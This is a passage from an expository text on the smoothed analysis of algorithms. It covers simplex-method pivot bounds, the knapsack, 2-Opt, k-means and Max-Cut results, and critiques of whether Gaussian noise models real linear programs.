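At t = 0 these are the simplified constraints, and at t = 1 they are Ax ≤ b. The method follows another shadow path along which t increases from 0. When t reaches 1, the method has found a vertex of the original program. If t cannot reach 1, no point satisfies all the original constraints.

Borgwardt had already devised a simpler way to handle the first stage, which Dadush and Huiberts also describe. It sets all but two variables to zero, solves that small program, and then frees one variable at a time, which takes up to d shadow paths. The random constraints add less overhead. Huiberts and colleagues state that, with them, the total number of pivots is at most twice the polygon bound for n + d constraints, plus four, provided σ is below a threshold that depends on d and n. Since then, any improvement in the polygon bound has carried over almost unchanged to the whole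 algorithm.

### The bounds from 2001 to 2025

Spielman and Teng counted the polygon's edges by sending rays out from the origin and bounding the probability that two neighbouring rays hit different edges. This required them to prove that short distances are improbable, which is harder than proving that edges are long on average. Amit Deshpande and Spielman improved the dependence on σ in 2005, but squared the dependence on n. Vershynin measured the polygon from three viewpoints instead of one and reduced the dependence on n to a power of log n.

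The table simplifies logarithms and shows only the terms that contain σ. The third and fifth columns give the value of the σ factor alone when σ = 0.01.

| | Polygon size | σ factor | Total pivots | σ factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^−6 d³ n | 10^12 | σ^−30 d^55 n^86 | 10^60 |
| Deshpande and Spielman | σ^−2 d n² log n | 10^4 | none listed | – |
| Vershynin | σ^−4 d³ | 10^8 | σ^−4 d³ log³ n | 10^8 |
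| Dadush and Huiberts | σ^−2 d² √(log n) | 10^4 | σ^−2 d² √(log n) | 10^4 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^−3/2 d^13/4 log^5/4 n | 10^3 | σ^−3/2 d^13/4 log^5/4 n | 10^3 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^−1/2 d^11/4 log^7/4 n (random plane) | 10 | σ^−1/2 d^11/4 log^7/4 n | 10 |

The noise factor in the total has fallen from 10^60 to 10, but this factor alone does not determine the total. Vershynin's total also contains a term of order d^9. Ignoring logarithms, that term is 10^18 with 100 variables and σ = 0.01, while the term in the table is 10^14.

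A bound with a smaller power of 1/σ can also have a larger power of d. Leaving out logarithms, Huiberts and colleagues' bound is lower than Dadush and Huiberts' only when σ is below d^(−5/2), or 0.00001 for 100 variables. Bach and Huiberts' bound is lower than Dadush and Huiberts' when σ is below 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 variables. This includes every σ for which a row has more structure than noise.

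For 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, the original bound is about 10^428 pivots and the newest is about 10^8, ignoring constant factors. In practice, the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to d + n, which is 1,100 here. The remaining gap comes mainly from the powers of d and no longer from the noise.

### A random second objective

Before 2025, the polygon bounds had to hold for any plane the adversary chose, including one tilted so that whole faces of the polyhedron nearly collapsed in the projection. Only the noise in the constraints could prevent this collapse. The proof by Huiberts and colleagues uses that noise once to show that a typical vertex on the path is well shaped, and again to show that the plane is not too close to a face. According to Bach and Huiberts, each use multiplies the bound by at least σ^−1/2.

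Bach and Huiberts let the algorithm draw the second objective, a vector Z, at random from a distribution that is the same in every direction. The algorithm finds the vertex that is optimal for Z, then follows the shadow path from Z to c. The adversary still chooses A, b and c, but without knowing Z. The expected number of pivots is an average over both the noise and the algorithm's random choices.

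The improvement comes from using these two sources of randomness for different purposes. At any vertex on the path, the current objective is a sum of the d tight rows with non-negative weights, and the vertex stays optimal until one weight falls to zero. The randomness of Z alone ensures that, for 99% of the vertices on most of the path, all d weights are at some moment at least about 0.005/d. The noise in the constraints is needed in only one step, to ensure that at least 80% of the vertices clear every constraint that is not tight by a margin of order σ/(d log n)^(3/2), relative to the vertex's distance from the origin.

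A pivot to a neighbouring vertex loosens one tight constraint. Under the objective at that favourable moment, the values of the two vertices differ by at least the weight of that constraint times the clearance. This product is proportional to σ and plays the same role as γ in the argument about edges and angles. A separation of order σ gives a count of order 1/√σ, compared with the earlier σ^−3/2 from a separation of order σ³.

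Near the end of the path, the mixture is almost equal to c, so very little of Z's randomness remains. Bach and Huiberts treat this last stretch separately and show that it contains at most seven vertices on average.

A bound of σ^−1/2 may not hold for the worst fixed plane. Huiberts and colleagues built a program with 4d − 13 constraints whose shadow on one particular plane has, after the noise, at least about σ^−1/2/√d or 2^d corners, whichever is smaller. In their numerical experiments, the number of corners seemed to grow faster, like σ^−3/4. If that pattern holds in general, a random plane is provably better than the worst fixed one.

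### What "optimal noise dependence" means

Bach and Huiberts also proved a lower bound that nearly matches their upper bound in σ. They take ⌊(4/σ)^d⌋ constraints whose rows point in every direction, so densely that any direction is within σ of some row. With every limit equal to 1, the polyhedron is almost a round ball, and the noise barely changes its shape. Each vertex is then optimal only for a small patch of objectives, whose width is about √σ apart from factors of d and log n. A path from the lowest vertex to the highest has to cross enough patches to turn the objective right round. With probability at least 1 − n^−d, it therefore takes at least

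√(d − 1) / (24 √(σ √ln(4/σ)))

pivots. This is a bound on the shortest route along the edges, so no pivot rule can do better.

The path lengths that the theorem guarantees are small. With three variables and σ = 0.00001, the program has 6.4 × 10^16 constraints, and the theorem guarantees only that the path takes at least ten pivots. The theorem is useful because it implies that any upper bound on the length of these paths that is polynomial in d, 1/σ and log n must contain 1/σ to a power of at least 1/2. Bach and Huiberts call their algorithm's noise dependence optimal in this sense, up to logarithmic factors.

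The algorithm may still be far from optimal. The upper bound grows like d^11/4 and the lower bound only like d^1/2, so the right power of d is unknown. The lower bound also does not rule out a smaller power of 1/σ for programs with a moderate number of constraints, because its construction needs exponentially many. A bound that grew with a small power of n, instead of log n, could also depend less on σ. Bach and Huiberts warn against using the result to predict how the simplex method performs on real problems. When the noise is large, they expect the true count to approach Borgwardt's d^3/2 √(log n), but their upper bound gives d³ log² n.

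### The rules that solvers use

All the upper bounds in the table apply only to versions of the shadow vertex rule designed to make the proofs work, not to Dantzig's rule, Bland's rule or steepest edge. Dadush and Huiberts describe the dual steepest-edge method as dominant in practice for the sequences of linear programs that arise in integer programming, where the variables must be whole numbers. This method applies steepest edge to a companion program with the same optimal value, and it quickly finds a new optimum after a small change to the constraints.

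Spielman and Teng noticed that several of the classical rules still take exponentially many pivots on known hard programs after exponentially small noise is added. These rules therefore cannot have a smoothed bound that is polynomial in n and grows more slowly than every fixed power of 1/σ. A bound with a fixed power of 1/σ, like those in the table, remains possible.

The theorems also imply that random perturbations create short paths between vertices, as Vershynin observed, and these paths exist whichever pivot rule the solver uses. A solver that uses steepest edge on a perturbed program therefore has a short path available, but the proofs do not show that it will take one.

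## Other algorithms that noise makes fast, and problems it leaves hard

Spielman and Teng's theorem concerns linear programming, which algorithms other than the simplex method solve in polynomial time even in the worst case. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no such algorithm. But small random errors in the data make it solvable in polynomial time on average, and the proof is much shorter than the one for the simplex method. Similar arguments give polynomial bounds on the running time of two popular search methods, 2-Opt and k-means. Some other hard problems stay hard under the same noise.

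### The knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, each of n items has a weight and a profit, and the task is to find the most profitable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. There are 2^n sets, but most are not worth considering. One set *dominates* another if it weighs no more, earns no less, and is lighter or more profitable. A set is *Pareto-optimal* if no other set dominates it. At least one best choice is Pareto-optimal, because any set that dominates a best choice also fits in the knapsack and earns at least as much. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem by listing all the Pareto-optimal sets and taking the most profitable one that fits.

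George Nemhauser and Zev Ullmann's 1969 algorithm builds this list one item at a time. It copies the current list, adds the new item to every set in the copy, merges the two lists by weight, and deletes every set that another one dominates. Deleting these sets is safe because if one set dominates another, it still does after the same item is added to both, so a deleted set could never have led to a Pareto-optimal one. The work for each item is proportional to the length of the list at that point.

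Manthey and Röglin's *Smoothed Analysis* gives an example with three items, whose (weight, profit) pairs are (8, 6), (4, 5) and (6, 4). The table shows the list after each item, with each set also written as (weight, profit).

| Items so far | Pareto-optimal sets |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0), (8, 6) |
| 1, 2 | (0, 0), (4, 5), (8, 6), (12, 11) |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0), (4, 5), (8, 6), (10, 9), (12, 11), (18, 15) |

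In the last round, adding item 3 to the four existing sets gives (6, 4), (10, 9), (14, 10) and (18, 15). The algorithm deletes (6, 4) because (4, 5) is lighter and has a higher profit, and likewise deletes (14, 10) because of (12, 11). If the weight limit is 13, the answer is (12, 11), which consists of items 1 and 2.

An adversary can prevent all deletions. If item i has weight 2^i and profit 2^i, all sets have different weights and a heavier set always has a higher profit, so no set dominates another. With 50 items the list grows to about 10^15 sets.

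### Why noise keeps the list short

This example works only with exact numbers. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) gives a simplified version of the proof that Röglin, Beier and Vöcking developed. The adversary chooses the profits exactly, but for each weight chooses a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 that never exceeds φ, which corresponds to 1/σ. The total weight of any set then lies between 0 and n. The proof cuts this range into strips of width h and lets h shrink towards zero.

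When the strips are thin enough, two sets almost never share one. Any two sets differ in some item. Once all the other weights are fixed, the two totals are within h of each other only if that item's weight lands in a particular interval of width 2h, which has probability at most 2φh. There are fewer than 4^n pairs of sets, so the probability that some pair is this close is below 4^n · 2φh. Since 4^n does not depend on h, this bound goes to zero as h does. The list never has more than 2^n sets, so the cases where two sets are too close contribute an amount to its expected length that also goes to zero. It is therefore enough to count the strips that contain a Pareto-optimal set.

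The main idea of the proof is to bound the probability that the strip from t to t + h contains a Pareto-optimal set by adding up over the n items. Adding up over all 2^n sets would give a useless bound of 2^n · φh. The *winner* is the most profitable set that weighs at most t. Every set that earns more than the winner must weigh more than t, and the *loser* is the lightest of these. The loser is the next Pareto-optimal set above weight t, so the strip contains a Pareto-optimal set exactly when the loser weighs at most t + h.

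The loser is heavier than the winner, so it contains some item i that the winner lacks. Suppose every weight except item i's is fixed.

1. The winner is the best set without item i that weighs at most t. The weight of item i does not affect any of the sets without it, so the winner is already determined.
2. The profits are fixed, so the sets that contain item i and earn more than the winner are determined too.
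3. A change in the weight of item i shifts the weights of all these sets equally, so the same one is always the lightest. This is the loser.
4. The loser falls in the strip only if the weight of item i lands in one particular interval of width h, which has probability at most φh.

Any of the n items could be item i, so the strip contains a Pareto-optimal set with probability at most nφh. There are n/h strips. Adding 1 for the empty set, which is always Pareto-optimal, gives

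E[length of the list] ≤ (n/h) · nφh + 1 = n²φ + 1.

The three-item example illustrates the four steps for the strip from 9 to 10. The winner is item 1 alone, with weight 8 and profit 6, and the loser is items 2 and 3 together, with weight 10 and profit 9. We now suppose that the weight of item 2 is unknown. The sets that contain item 2 and earn more than 6 are {2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Without item 2, they weigh 6, 8 and 14, so {2, 3} is the lightest whatever item 2 weighs. Its total weight falls in the strip only if item 2 weighs between 3 and 4.

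With 50 items and φ = 100, which lets the adversary fix each weight to within 0.01, the bound on the list's length is 250,001 sets. The running time depends on the lengths of the lists at every stage, and the bounds for all stages add up to order n³φ, or about 4 million sets here.

The bound on every stage matters because the intermediate lists can be long even when the final list is short. Röglin wrote in 2020 that he knew of no family of inputs with a polynomially long final list and an intermediate list of more than polynomial length. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) reports inputs on which the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm's running time is not polynomial in the length of its output. The construction started from an example generated by FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write candidate programs. The smoothed bound still holds because it applies to each intermediate list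 separately.

### How far the knapsack result extends

In 2004, Beier and Vöcking proved the first bounds, of order n⁴φ for the length of the list and n⁵φ for the running time. *The smoothed number of Pareto-optimal solutions in bicriteria integer optimization* (Beier, Röglin and colleagues, 2022) proves the improved bound of order n²φ for the list's length, with random profits and arbitrary weights. According to Röglin, a lower bound of the same order by Tobias Brunsch shows that neither exponent can be reduced.

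The proof barely depends on the knapsack setting, and with small changes it still works if the adversary allows only certain sets of items and assigns each allowed set any profit. For example, the items can be the edges of a road network, and the allowed sets can be the routes between two towns, where each route has a cost and a travel time. If the network has m edges, the expected number of Pareto-optimal routes is of order m²φ.

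In practice the number can be much smaller. Röglin describes an experiment in which Matthias Müller-Hannemann and Karsten Weihe compared connections in the German railway timetable by travel time, fare and number of changes. No pair of stations had more than eight Pareto-optimal connections. For a network with only 1,000 edges, m²φ is at least a million even with two criteria. Röglin suggests that correlation may explain the difference, because a slow train is often an indirect one, whereas the random numbers in the model are independent.

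More objectives make the proof much harder. Röglin and Teng (2009) obtained the first polynomial bound for any fixed number of random objectives, but its exponents grow very fast with that number. Moitra and O'Donnell (2010), in *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts*, calculate that with three random objectives the earlier bound is roughly n^97 when n is above 2^453787938, and worse when n is smaller. Their own bound for this case is of order n⁶φ⁶.

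A short list also helps only if it can be produced quickly. The theorem implies that a travelling salesman who cares about both distance and cost has, on average, only polynomially many Pareto-optimal tours to choose from, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. For spanning trees, which connect all the vertices of a graph without forming a loop, Röglin reports that the best method known is essentially to list every tree and delete the dominated ones.

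The analysis of the knapsack problem led to a better algorithm. The strongest knapsack solvers rank items by profit per unit of weight, decide the clear cases, and search only among the few borderline items. Beier and Vöcking replaced that search with the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm. Manthey and Röglin report that the combination was orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier methods on several classes of random inputs.

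### 2-Opt for the travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. The 2-Opt method starts with any tour, removes two of its edges and reconnects the pieces the other way if that makes the tour shorter. It repeats this until no such exchange helps. Suppose the cities are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the tour follows two opposite sides and both diagonals. Its length is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Replacing the diagonals with the other two sides gives a tour of length 4, and the method stops.

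2-Opt is a *local search* method, which makes small changes to a solution for as long as they improve it. In *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search Algorithms*, Manthey (2015) explains that smoothed analyses of such methods all rest on the same calculation. For example, if the first tour has length at most 10 and every step saves at least 0.001, the method takes at most 10,000 steps. An adversary who wants a long run therefore needs a huge number of tiny improvements. Englert, Röglin and Vöcking constructed such an input from 8m points in the plane, on which 2-Opt can take 2^(m+3) − 14 steps.

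Noise makes tiny improvements unlikely. Suppose a step replaces the edges AB and CD with AC and BD. In his lecture notes, Manthey simplifies the algebra by using the squares of the distances. If B, C and D are fixed, the improvement then depends only on how far A lies along the direction of the line through B and C, and it changes at a rate of twice the distance BC. For the improvement to lie between 0 and h, that coordinate of A must fall in an interval of width h/(2·BC). With Gaussian noise, this has probability at most

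h / (4σ · BC).

If B and C are 0.5 apart and σ = 0.01, an improvement of less than one millionth has probability at most 1 in 20,000. The adversary can place B and C at the same spot, but the noise then typically separates them by order σ. This small separation contributes a second factor of 1/σ, so the probability is at most of order h/σ² for any choice of four cities.

There are about n⁴ ways to choose the four cities, so some step improves the tour by less than h with probability at most of order n⁴h/σ². The initial tour has length at most 18n with very high probability, so a run of t steps must include an improvement of at most 18n/t. The probability of such a run is therefore at most of order n⁵/(tσ²). The expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities for t up to the number of possible tours, and summing 1/t over that range adds a factor of about n log n.

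Englert and his co-authors improved on this by analysing pairs of steps in which one step inserts an edge and the other removes it. Any sufficiently long run contains many such pairs that involve at least five cities. Both steps in a pair have to be small, and they depend on partly different noise, so the probability that this happens for any pair is of order n⁶h²/σ⁴. A run of t steps then has probability at most of order n⁸/(t²σ⁴). Because the sum of 1/t² converges, the expected number of steps is of order n⁴/σ² for squared distances. For ordinary distances, Manthey states a bound of order n⁴/σ⁴.

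These bounds apply when σ is at most 1/(2√(n ln n)). At that maximum, n⁴/σ⁴ is of order n⁶ log² n. For 800 cities and σ = 0.005, n⁴/σ⁴ is about 7 × 10^20, compared with at least 10^31 steps for the worst arrangement of 800 points. In practice, the running time of 2-Opt grows more slowly than n², which is 640,000 for 800 cities. The calculation treats every step as the smallest possible improvement, although, as Manthey notes, some steps are likely to shorten the tour much more.

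2-Opt may finish quickly but return a poor tour. Manthey's 2015 survey reports that, after noise, the worst tour at which 2-Opt can stop is at most on the order of log(1/σ) times as long as the best tour. Simple tour-construction methods guarantee a factor of 2 without any noise. The survey also lists smoothed results on the quality of solutions found by local search in scheduling, where the method moves jobs between machines.

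### The k-means method

The k-means method, or Lloyd's method, divides n data points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The objective to minimise is the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres, and neither step can increase it.

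With points at 0, 2, 3 and 10 on a line and initial centres at 0 and 2, the first assignment gives the clusters {0} and {2, 3, 10}, whose averages are 0 and 5. The point 2 is now closer to 0 than to 5, so it changes cluster. The centres move to 1 and 6.5, and then the point 3 changes cluster too. The method stops with {0, 2, 3} and {10}. The objective after each recentring is 38, then 26.5, then about 4.7.

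Andrea Vattani proved that the number of iterations can be exponential in k even when all the points lie in a plane. With Gaussian noise of size σ on the points, David Arthur, Manthey and Röglin proved a polynomial bound. Manthey and Röglin give it as

O(n^34 k^34 d^8 log⁴ n / σ⁶),

where d is the number of coordinates of each point.

As with 2-Opt, the proof has to show that the objective cannot keep falling by tiny amounts. When a centre with m points moves a distance r, the objective falls by mr². When a point changes cluster, the objective falls by twice the distance between the two centres times the point's distance from the boundary halfway between them. In the example, the point 2 is 0.5 from the boundary at 2.5, and the centres are 5 apart, so moving it to the other cluster lowers the objective by 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5. So progress is slow only if the centres hardly move and every point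 that changes cluster lies very close to a boundary.

A single iteration of this kind does not seem rare enough for the proof. The boundaries depend on the centres, which are averages of the noisy points, so a point's noise is not independent of the boundary it must be far from. The proof therefore considers several consecutive iterations. If the centres barely move during these iterations, the boundaries barely move either, and with high probability at least one of the points that change cluster is far from its boundary.

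For 1,000 points in the plane, ten clusters and σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound on k-means is about 10^148 iterations. The known worst-case upper bound is a polynomial in n^(kd), which is 10^60 here. The smoothed bound is smaller when k and d are large, because its exponents are fixed while those of the worst-case bound grow with k and d. People use k-means mainly because it is fast, and a bound of 10^148 cannot explain that speed quantitatively. Manthey and Röglin describe such results as more qualitative than quantitative, and cite the large reductions in the simplex bound as a reason to expect better bounds.

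### Local Max-Cut

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. The *flip* method moves one vertex at a time to the other group whenever this increases the total. On some graphs it takes exponentially many moves.

Moving a vertex to the other group gains the weights of its edges within its own group and loses the weights of its edges to the other group. If the vertex has m neighbours, there are 2^m ways to distribute them between the groups. For each distribution, the gain lies between 0 and h with probability at most φh, because one edge's weight has to land in a particular interval. With n vertices, each with at most m neighbours, the probability that any move has such a small gain is at most n · 2^m · φh. This bound is useful if m is at most log₂ n, because 2^m is then at most n, but with 100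 neighbours 2^m is about 10^30.

Robert Elsässer and Tobias Tscheuschner proved a polynomial smoothed bound for graphs in which the number of neighbours grows at most logarithmically with n. For general graphs, Michael Etscheid and Röglin analysed long sequences of moves together and obtained a bound polynomial in φ and n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential.

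*On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2022; revised July 2025) derives many such results from one general framework. It strengthens the polynomial bound for Max-Cut on graphs with few neighbours per vertex, and extends the polynomial bound for 2-Opt to exchanges of any fixed number of edges and to problems in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The framework also covers network coordination games, in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of neighbours in a graph. The paper improves the smoothed bound for these games from slightly more than polynomial to polynomial when every player has at most a constant number of neighbours.

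### Which optimization problems noise makes easy

The bounds for 2-Opt and k-means are on the time to reach a solution that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one. For a large class of problems, a simple criterion determines whether noise makes finding the best solution easy.

A *binary optimization problem* consists of n yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pack an item or use a road. Each "yes" contributes a given number to the total value, and the task is to find the allowed combination of choices with the best total. An algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial* if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in C, the largest number in the input. Writing C takes only about log C digits, so such an algorithm can still take exponential time when the numbers are long.

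Beier and Vöcking proved in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization* that a binary optimization problem has polynomial smoothed complexity if and only if some randomized algorithm solves it in pseudo-polynomial time in the worst case. Roughgarden (2017) calls this characterization "surprisingly crisp" in *Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms*.

The knapsack problem is one that noise makes fast to solve. If the n items have whole-number profits up to C, an algorithm can record the lightest set of items for each possible total profit. There are at most nC totals, and the algorithm passes through them once per item, so the work is of order n²C. For 50 items with profits up to 1,000, that is about 2.5 million steps.

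To use such an algorithm on noisy data, one rounds the numbers. Rounding is safe if the best solution beats the second best by a clear margin, and an argument like the one about winners and losers guarantees this with high probability. Röglin states that the margin is below h with probability at most 2nφh. With n = 100 and φ = 100, the margin is at least 5 × 10^−7 with probability at least 99%. Rounding each number to 28 binary places changes the difference between any two solutions by less than that, so the best solution stays the best. Multiplying by 2^28 turns the numbers into integers of at most about 270 million. In general, the integers need to be of order n²φ divided by the acceptable probability of failure, which is polynomial.

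If rounding fails, the algorithm can try again with more digits. Making the integers twice as large halves the probability of failure. If the running time is proportional to C, each further attempt adds about the same amount to the expected time, but if it is proportional to C², each attempt adds twice as much as the one before, and the expected time is no longer polynomial. Beier and Vöcking avoided this by using a definition of polynomial time similar to Levin's. Röglin and Teng later proved the theorem for expected running time by bounding the expected value of every fixed power of the number of Pareto-optimal solutions. Bläser and Manthey point out that this makes expected running time a robust measure for these problems, since squaring an algorithm's running time cannot turn a polynomial expectation into an exponential one.

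The travelling salesman problem remains hard under noise. It is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2, so its difficulty does not depend on large numbers. Suppose an algorithm could solve it on noisy distances in expected time polynomial in n and φ. To solve a problem with distances of 1 and 2, we could add a random amount between 0 and 1/(2n) to each distance and run the algorithm. A tour has n edges, so its length would grow by at most 1/2. Tours of different lengths originally differed by at least 1, so the best noisy tour would also be a best tour for the original distances. After we scale the noisy distances to fit between 0 and 1, φ is about 4n, so the procedure would take expected polynomial time. Every problem in NP would then have a randomized algorithm that never errs and runs in expected polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

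This argument needs noise that shrinks as the number of cities grows, so it does not rule out an algorithm that is fast for some fixed φ but slows down exponentially as φ increases. The theorem also lets the adversary choose exactly which combinations are allowed, and Röglin cautions that real problems often have helpful structure, such as a road network that can be drawn without crossings.

The criterion applies to problems, not to particular methods for solving them. The flip method for Max-Cut is pseudo-polynomial because every move gains at least 1 when the weights are whole numbers. In 2015 Manthey listed as an open question whether every pseudo-polynomial local search method also has polynomial smoothed running time.

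### Equilibria of two-player games

In a two-player game, each player chooses one of n actions, and two n-by-n tables list the players' payoffs for every pair of choices. A player's strategy assigns a probability to each action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise their expected payoff by switching alone. Every such game has at least one. The standard method for finding one, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, pivots from vertex to vertex much as the simplex method does, and also takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, so it was natural to hope that noise in the payoffs would make it fast.

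Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2006 that no algorithm for finding equilibria of two-player games is likely to have smoothed complexity polynomial in n and 1/σ. They proved that such an algorithm exists only if randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solution is certain to exist at the end of a path that may be exponentially long. The result is conditional, like the hardness of the travelling salesman problem, but it rests on a different assumption.

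If noise changes each payoff by at most 0.005, the average payoff from any pair of strategies also changes by at most 0.005. Neither player can gain by switching strategies in an equilibrium of the noisy game, so neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching in the original game. An algorithm that was fast on noisy games would therefore find approximate equilibria of every game, in time polynomial in n and 1 over the permitted error. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that even this approximate problem is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

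That argument, too, requires noise that shrinks as the game grows. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, even when the size of the noise does not depend on n.

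## Whether smoothed analysis explains practice

Among the goals of algorithm analysis, Roughgarden counts explaining observations such as the speed of the simplex method in practice. The analyst then works like a natural scientist, taking the speed as a fact and looking for a mathematical model that accounts for it. The explanation from smoothed analysis has two premises:

- Real linear programs contain noise of the modelled kind, which is random, independent from one number to the next, and present in every entry of A and b.
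- With such noise, the simplex method takes only polynomially many pivots on average, whatever the program looked like before.

If both claims are true, the simplex method should be fast in practice. The claim about pivots has been proved, at least for the shadow vertex rule, but the claim about data is empirical. Spielman and Teng support it only with the remark that most real problems come from inherently noisy data. *The Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, a NeurIPS talk abstract, concludes only that an algorithm with low smoothed complexity should perform well if random noise affects its inputs.

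### Three readings of the noise

Spielman and Teng's original paper contains three interpretations of the noise. It may be measurement error, as when a refinery's planners slightly misjudge how much petrol a barrel of crude yields. It may be rounding, because a small σ roughly corresponds to imprecision in the last digits of the data. Or it may have no physical meaning, in which case averaging over a program's neighbours measures how isolated the slow programs are, and a user would have to be unlucky to pick one.

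Spielman explained the idea of isolation in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview *What is smoothed analysis?*. He and Teng had set out to improve the simplex method by studying the linear programs on which it is slow. They failed, but they noticed that these programs were very hard to construct and looked bizarre even in three dimensions. Their theorem, he said, means that "anywhere you look, most cases around there will not be pathological". Teng pictured someone trying to build a slow example while wearing boxing gloves.

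Bach and colleagues test all three readings against what practitioners know about linear programs. They also criticize smoothed analysis as a scientific theory because σ has no fixed meaning. A defender faced with contrary evidence about measurement error can appeal to rounding or isolation instead.

### Noise in the zeros

Usually, under 0.1 per cent of the entries in a constraint matrix are non-zero. At that density, a matrix with 10,000 variables and 10,000 constraints has fewer than ten non-zero entries per row on average, but Gaussian noise makes all 100 million entries non-zero. Most of the zeros are not measurements. A zero may mean that a crew based in Lisbon does not work on a flight from Oslo, and measurement or rounding error would not turn it into 0.003.

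Sparsity is also a problem for the isolation reading. The slow programs that theorists have constructed are sparse too, and Gaussian noise produces a sparse program with probability zero. The theorem implies that most neighbours of any program are fast, but every sparse neighbour could be slow without changing the average. Spielman and Teng had made a similar complaint about average-case analysis.

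They suggested zero-preserving and relative perturbations for this reason, but Bach and colleagues point out that neither makes Bland's rule fast. Their example is a version of the Klee–Minty cube, here with coefficients of 1/4:

maximise x_d subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x_{j−1}/4 ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − x_{j−1}/4 for j = 2, …, d.

Each constraint contains at most two variables. When d = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1), and the objective rises from each corner to the next. A third variable adds a floor, x₃ = x₂/4, and a roof, x₃ = 1 − x₂/4. As in the earlier version of the cube, an improving path can run along the whole floor and return along the whole roof.

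Bland's rule leaves the lowest-numbered wall that it can leave with a gain. Its choice depends only on the sign of the gain, which depends on the signs of the coefficients and on the floor staying below the roof. Noise with σ = 0.01 typically changes a coefficient of 0.25 to something like 0.24 or 0.26, and would have to move it by 25 standard deviations to change its sign, so the path stays the same. If the two walls in each opposing pair have consecutive numbers, Bland's rule visits all 2^d corners. Under the numbering that gives 465 pivots for 12 variables, it still takes about 41 billion pivots for 50 variables.

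Ordinary Gaussian noise affects this cube differently because it fills in the zeros. On the floor of the 50-variable cube, x₁ influences x₅₀ only through the 48 variables in between, and raising x₁ by 1 raises x₅₀ by 4^−49, or about 3 × 10^−30. A filled-in zero links the two variables directly, with a positive or negative coefficient of about 0.01. This is far larger than the original effect and can reverse its sign. The construction therefore breaks because of noise in the zeros, which real data do not contain.

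The counterexample concerns only Bland's rule, so it doesn't show whether the shadow vertex rule or steepest edge is fast when the noise preserves zeros. According to Bach and colleagues, nobody has proposed another smoothed model that keeps programs sparse.

Gaussian noise destroys other structure as well. Suppose a model contains the equation x₁ + x₂ = 1, written as two opposite inequalities. Even if noise is added only to the two limits, independently, the program has no solution half the time. In other programs, more than d walls meet at a single vertex, and noise separates them. Spielman and Teng acknowledged that their model excludes such *degenerate* programs, and they posed the open problem of finding a kind of noise that preserves meaningful degeneracies.

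### Rounding and the precision of the data

Smoothed bounds fall as σ rises. If the noise represents rounding, this seems to imply that cruder data should make the simplex method faster. But solver developers tell users to write coefficients as whole numbers where possible, and otherwise with as many digits as the format allows, because imprecise data tend to make solvers perform worse.

Rounding can create corners that should not exist. The walls x + y/3 = 1 and 3x + y = 4, for example, are parallel. If the user types 0.333 instead of 1/3, they cross at (−332, 1000), and changing the right-hand side of the second equation by 0.001 moves the crossing point by about 1. A solver that treats this point as a corner has to work with very inaccurate numbers.

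This conflict is less damaging to the theorem than it looks. A smoothed guarantee concerns the slowest program an adversary can choose, and noise that speeds up that program may slow down an easy one. The theorem also counts pivots in exact arithmetic, while much of the trouble with rounded data comes from numerical errors during the calculation.

Rounding is still a poor candidate for the noise because it is so small. Double precision, the usual number format, is accurate to about one part in 10^16. Ignoring constant factors, the newest smoothed bound for 100 variables and 1,000 constraints is about 10^8 pivots when σ = 0.01, but about 10^15 when σ = 10^−16. Many programs also contain no rounding error. For example, the data in Kitahara and Mizuno's version of the Klee–Minty cube with 50 variables are all whole numbers below 2^50, which double precision stores exactly.

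### Errors that are not independent

Under the measurement-error reading, each number is slightly wrong independently of the others. Bach and colleagues test this on PILOT4, a real linear program studied in robust optimization. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as −15.79081 and 717.562256. If the irregular-looking weights change independently by as little as 0.1 per cent, the original solution violates the constraint by 150 per cent on average, falling about 35 short of the required 23.4.

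Bach and colleagues assume that the modeller built the model properly, and infer that its coefficients are highly accurate and may be related in ways that independent errors would destroy. For example, if a process turns crude oil into 50 per cent petrol, 30 per cent diesel and 20 per cent residue, the shares must add up to 100 per cent. An overestimate of one share therefore has to go with an underestimate of another, whereas independent errors would make the model create or destroy oil.

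PILOT4 might instead be a fragile model whose solution nobody should trust. A reader commenting on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview argued generally that if small measurement errors change the answer, the answer is probably not much use. The measurement-error reading would still be inadequate, because the theorem would then explain only why solvers reach useless answers quickly. A single program also cannot show how common such sensitivity is.

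Measurement error is a more plausible source of noise for some other algorithms. In the smoothed analysis of 2-Opt, the noise affects the positions of cities, and in the knapsack problem it can affect the weights of items. A surveyor's errors at two distant towns may well be independent, as may the errors in weighing two parcels, and neither problem has a pattern of zeros that the noise would destroy.

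### The reply from fine coincidences

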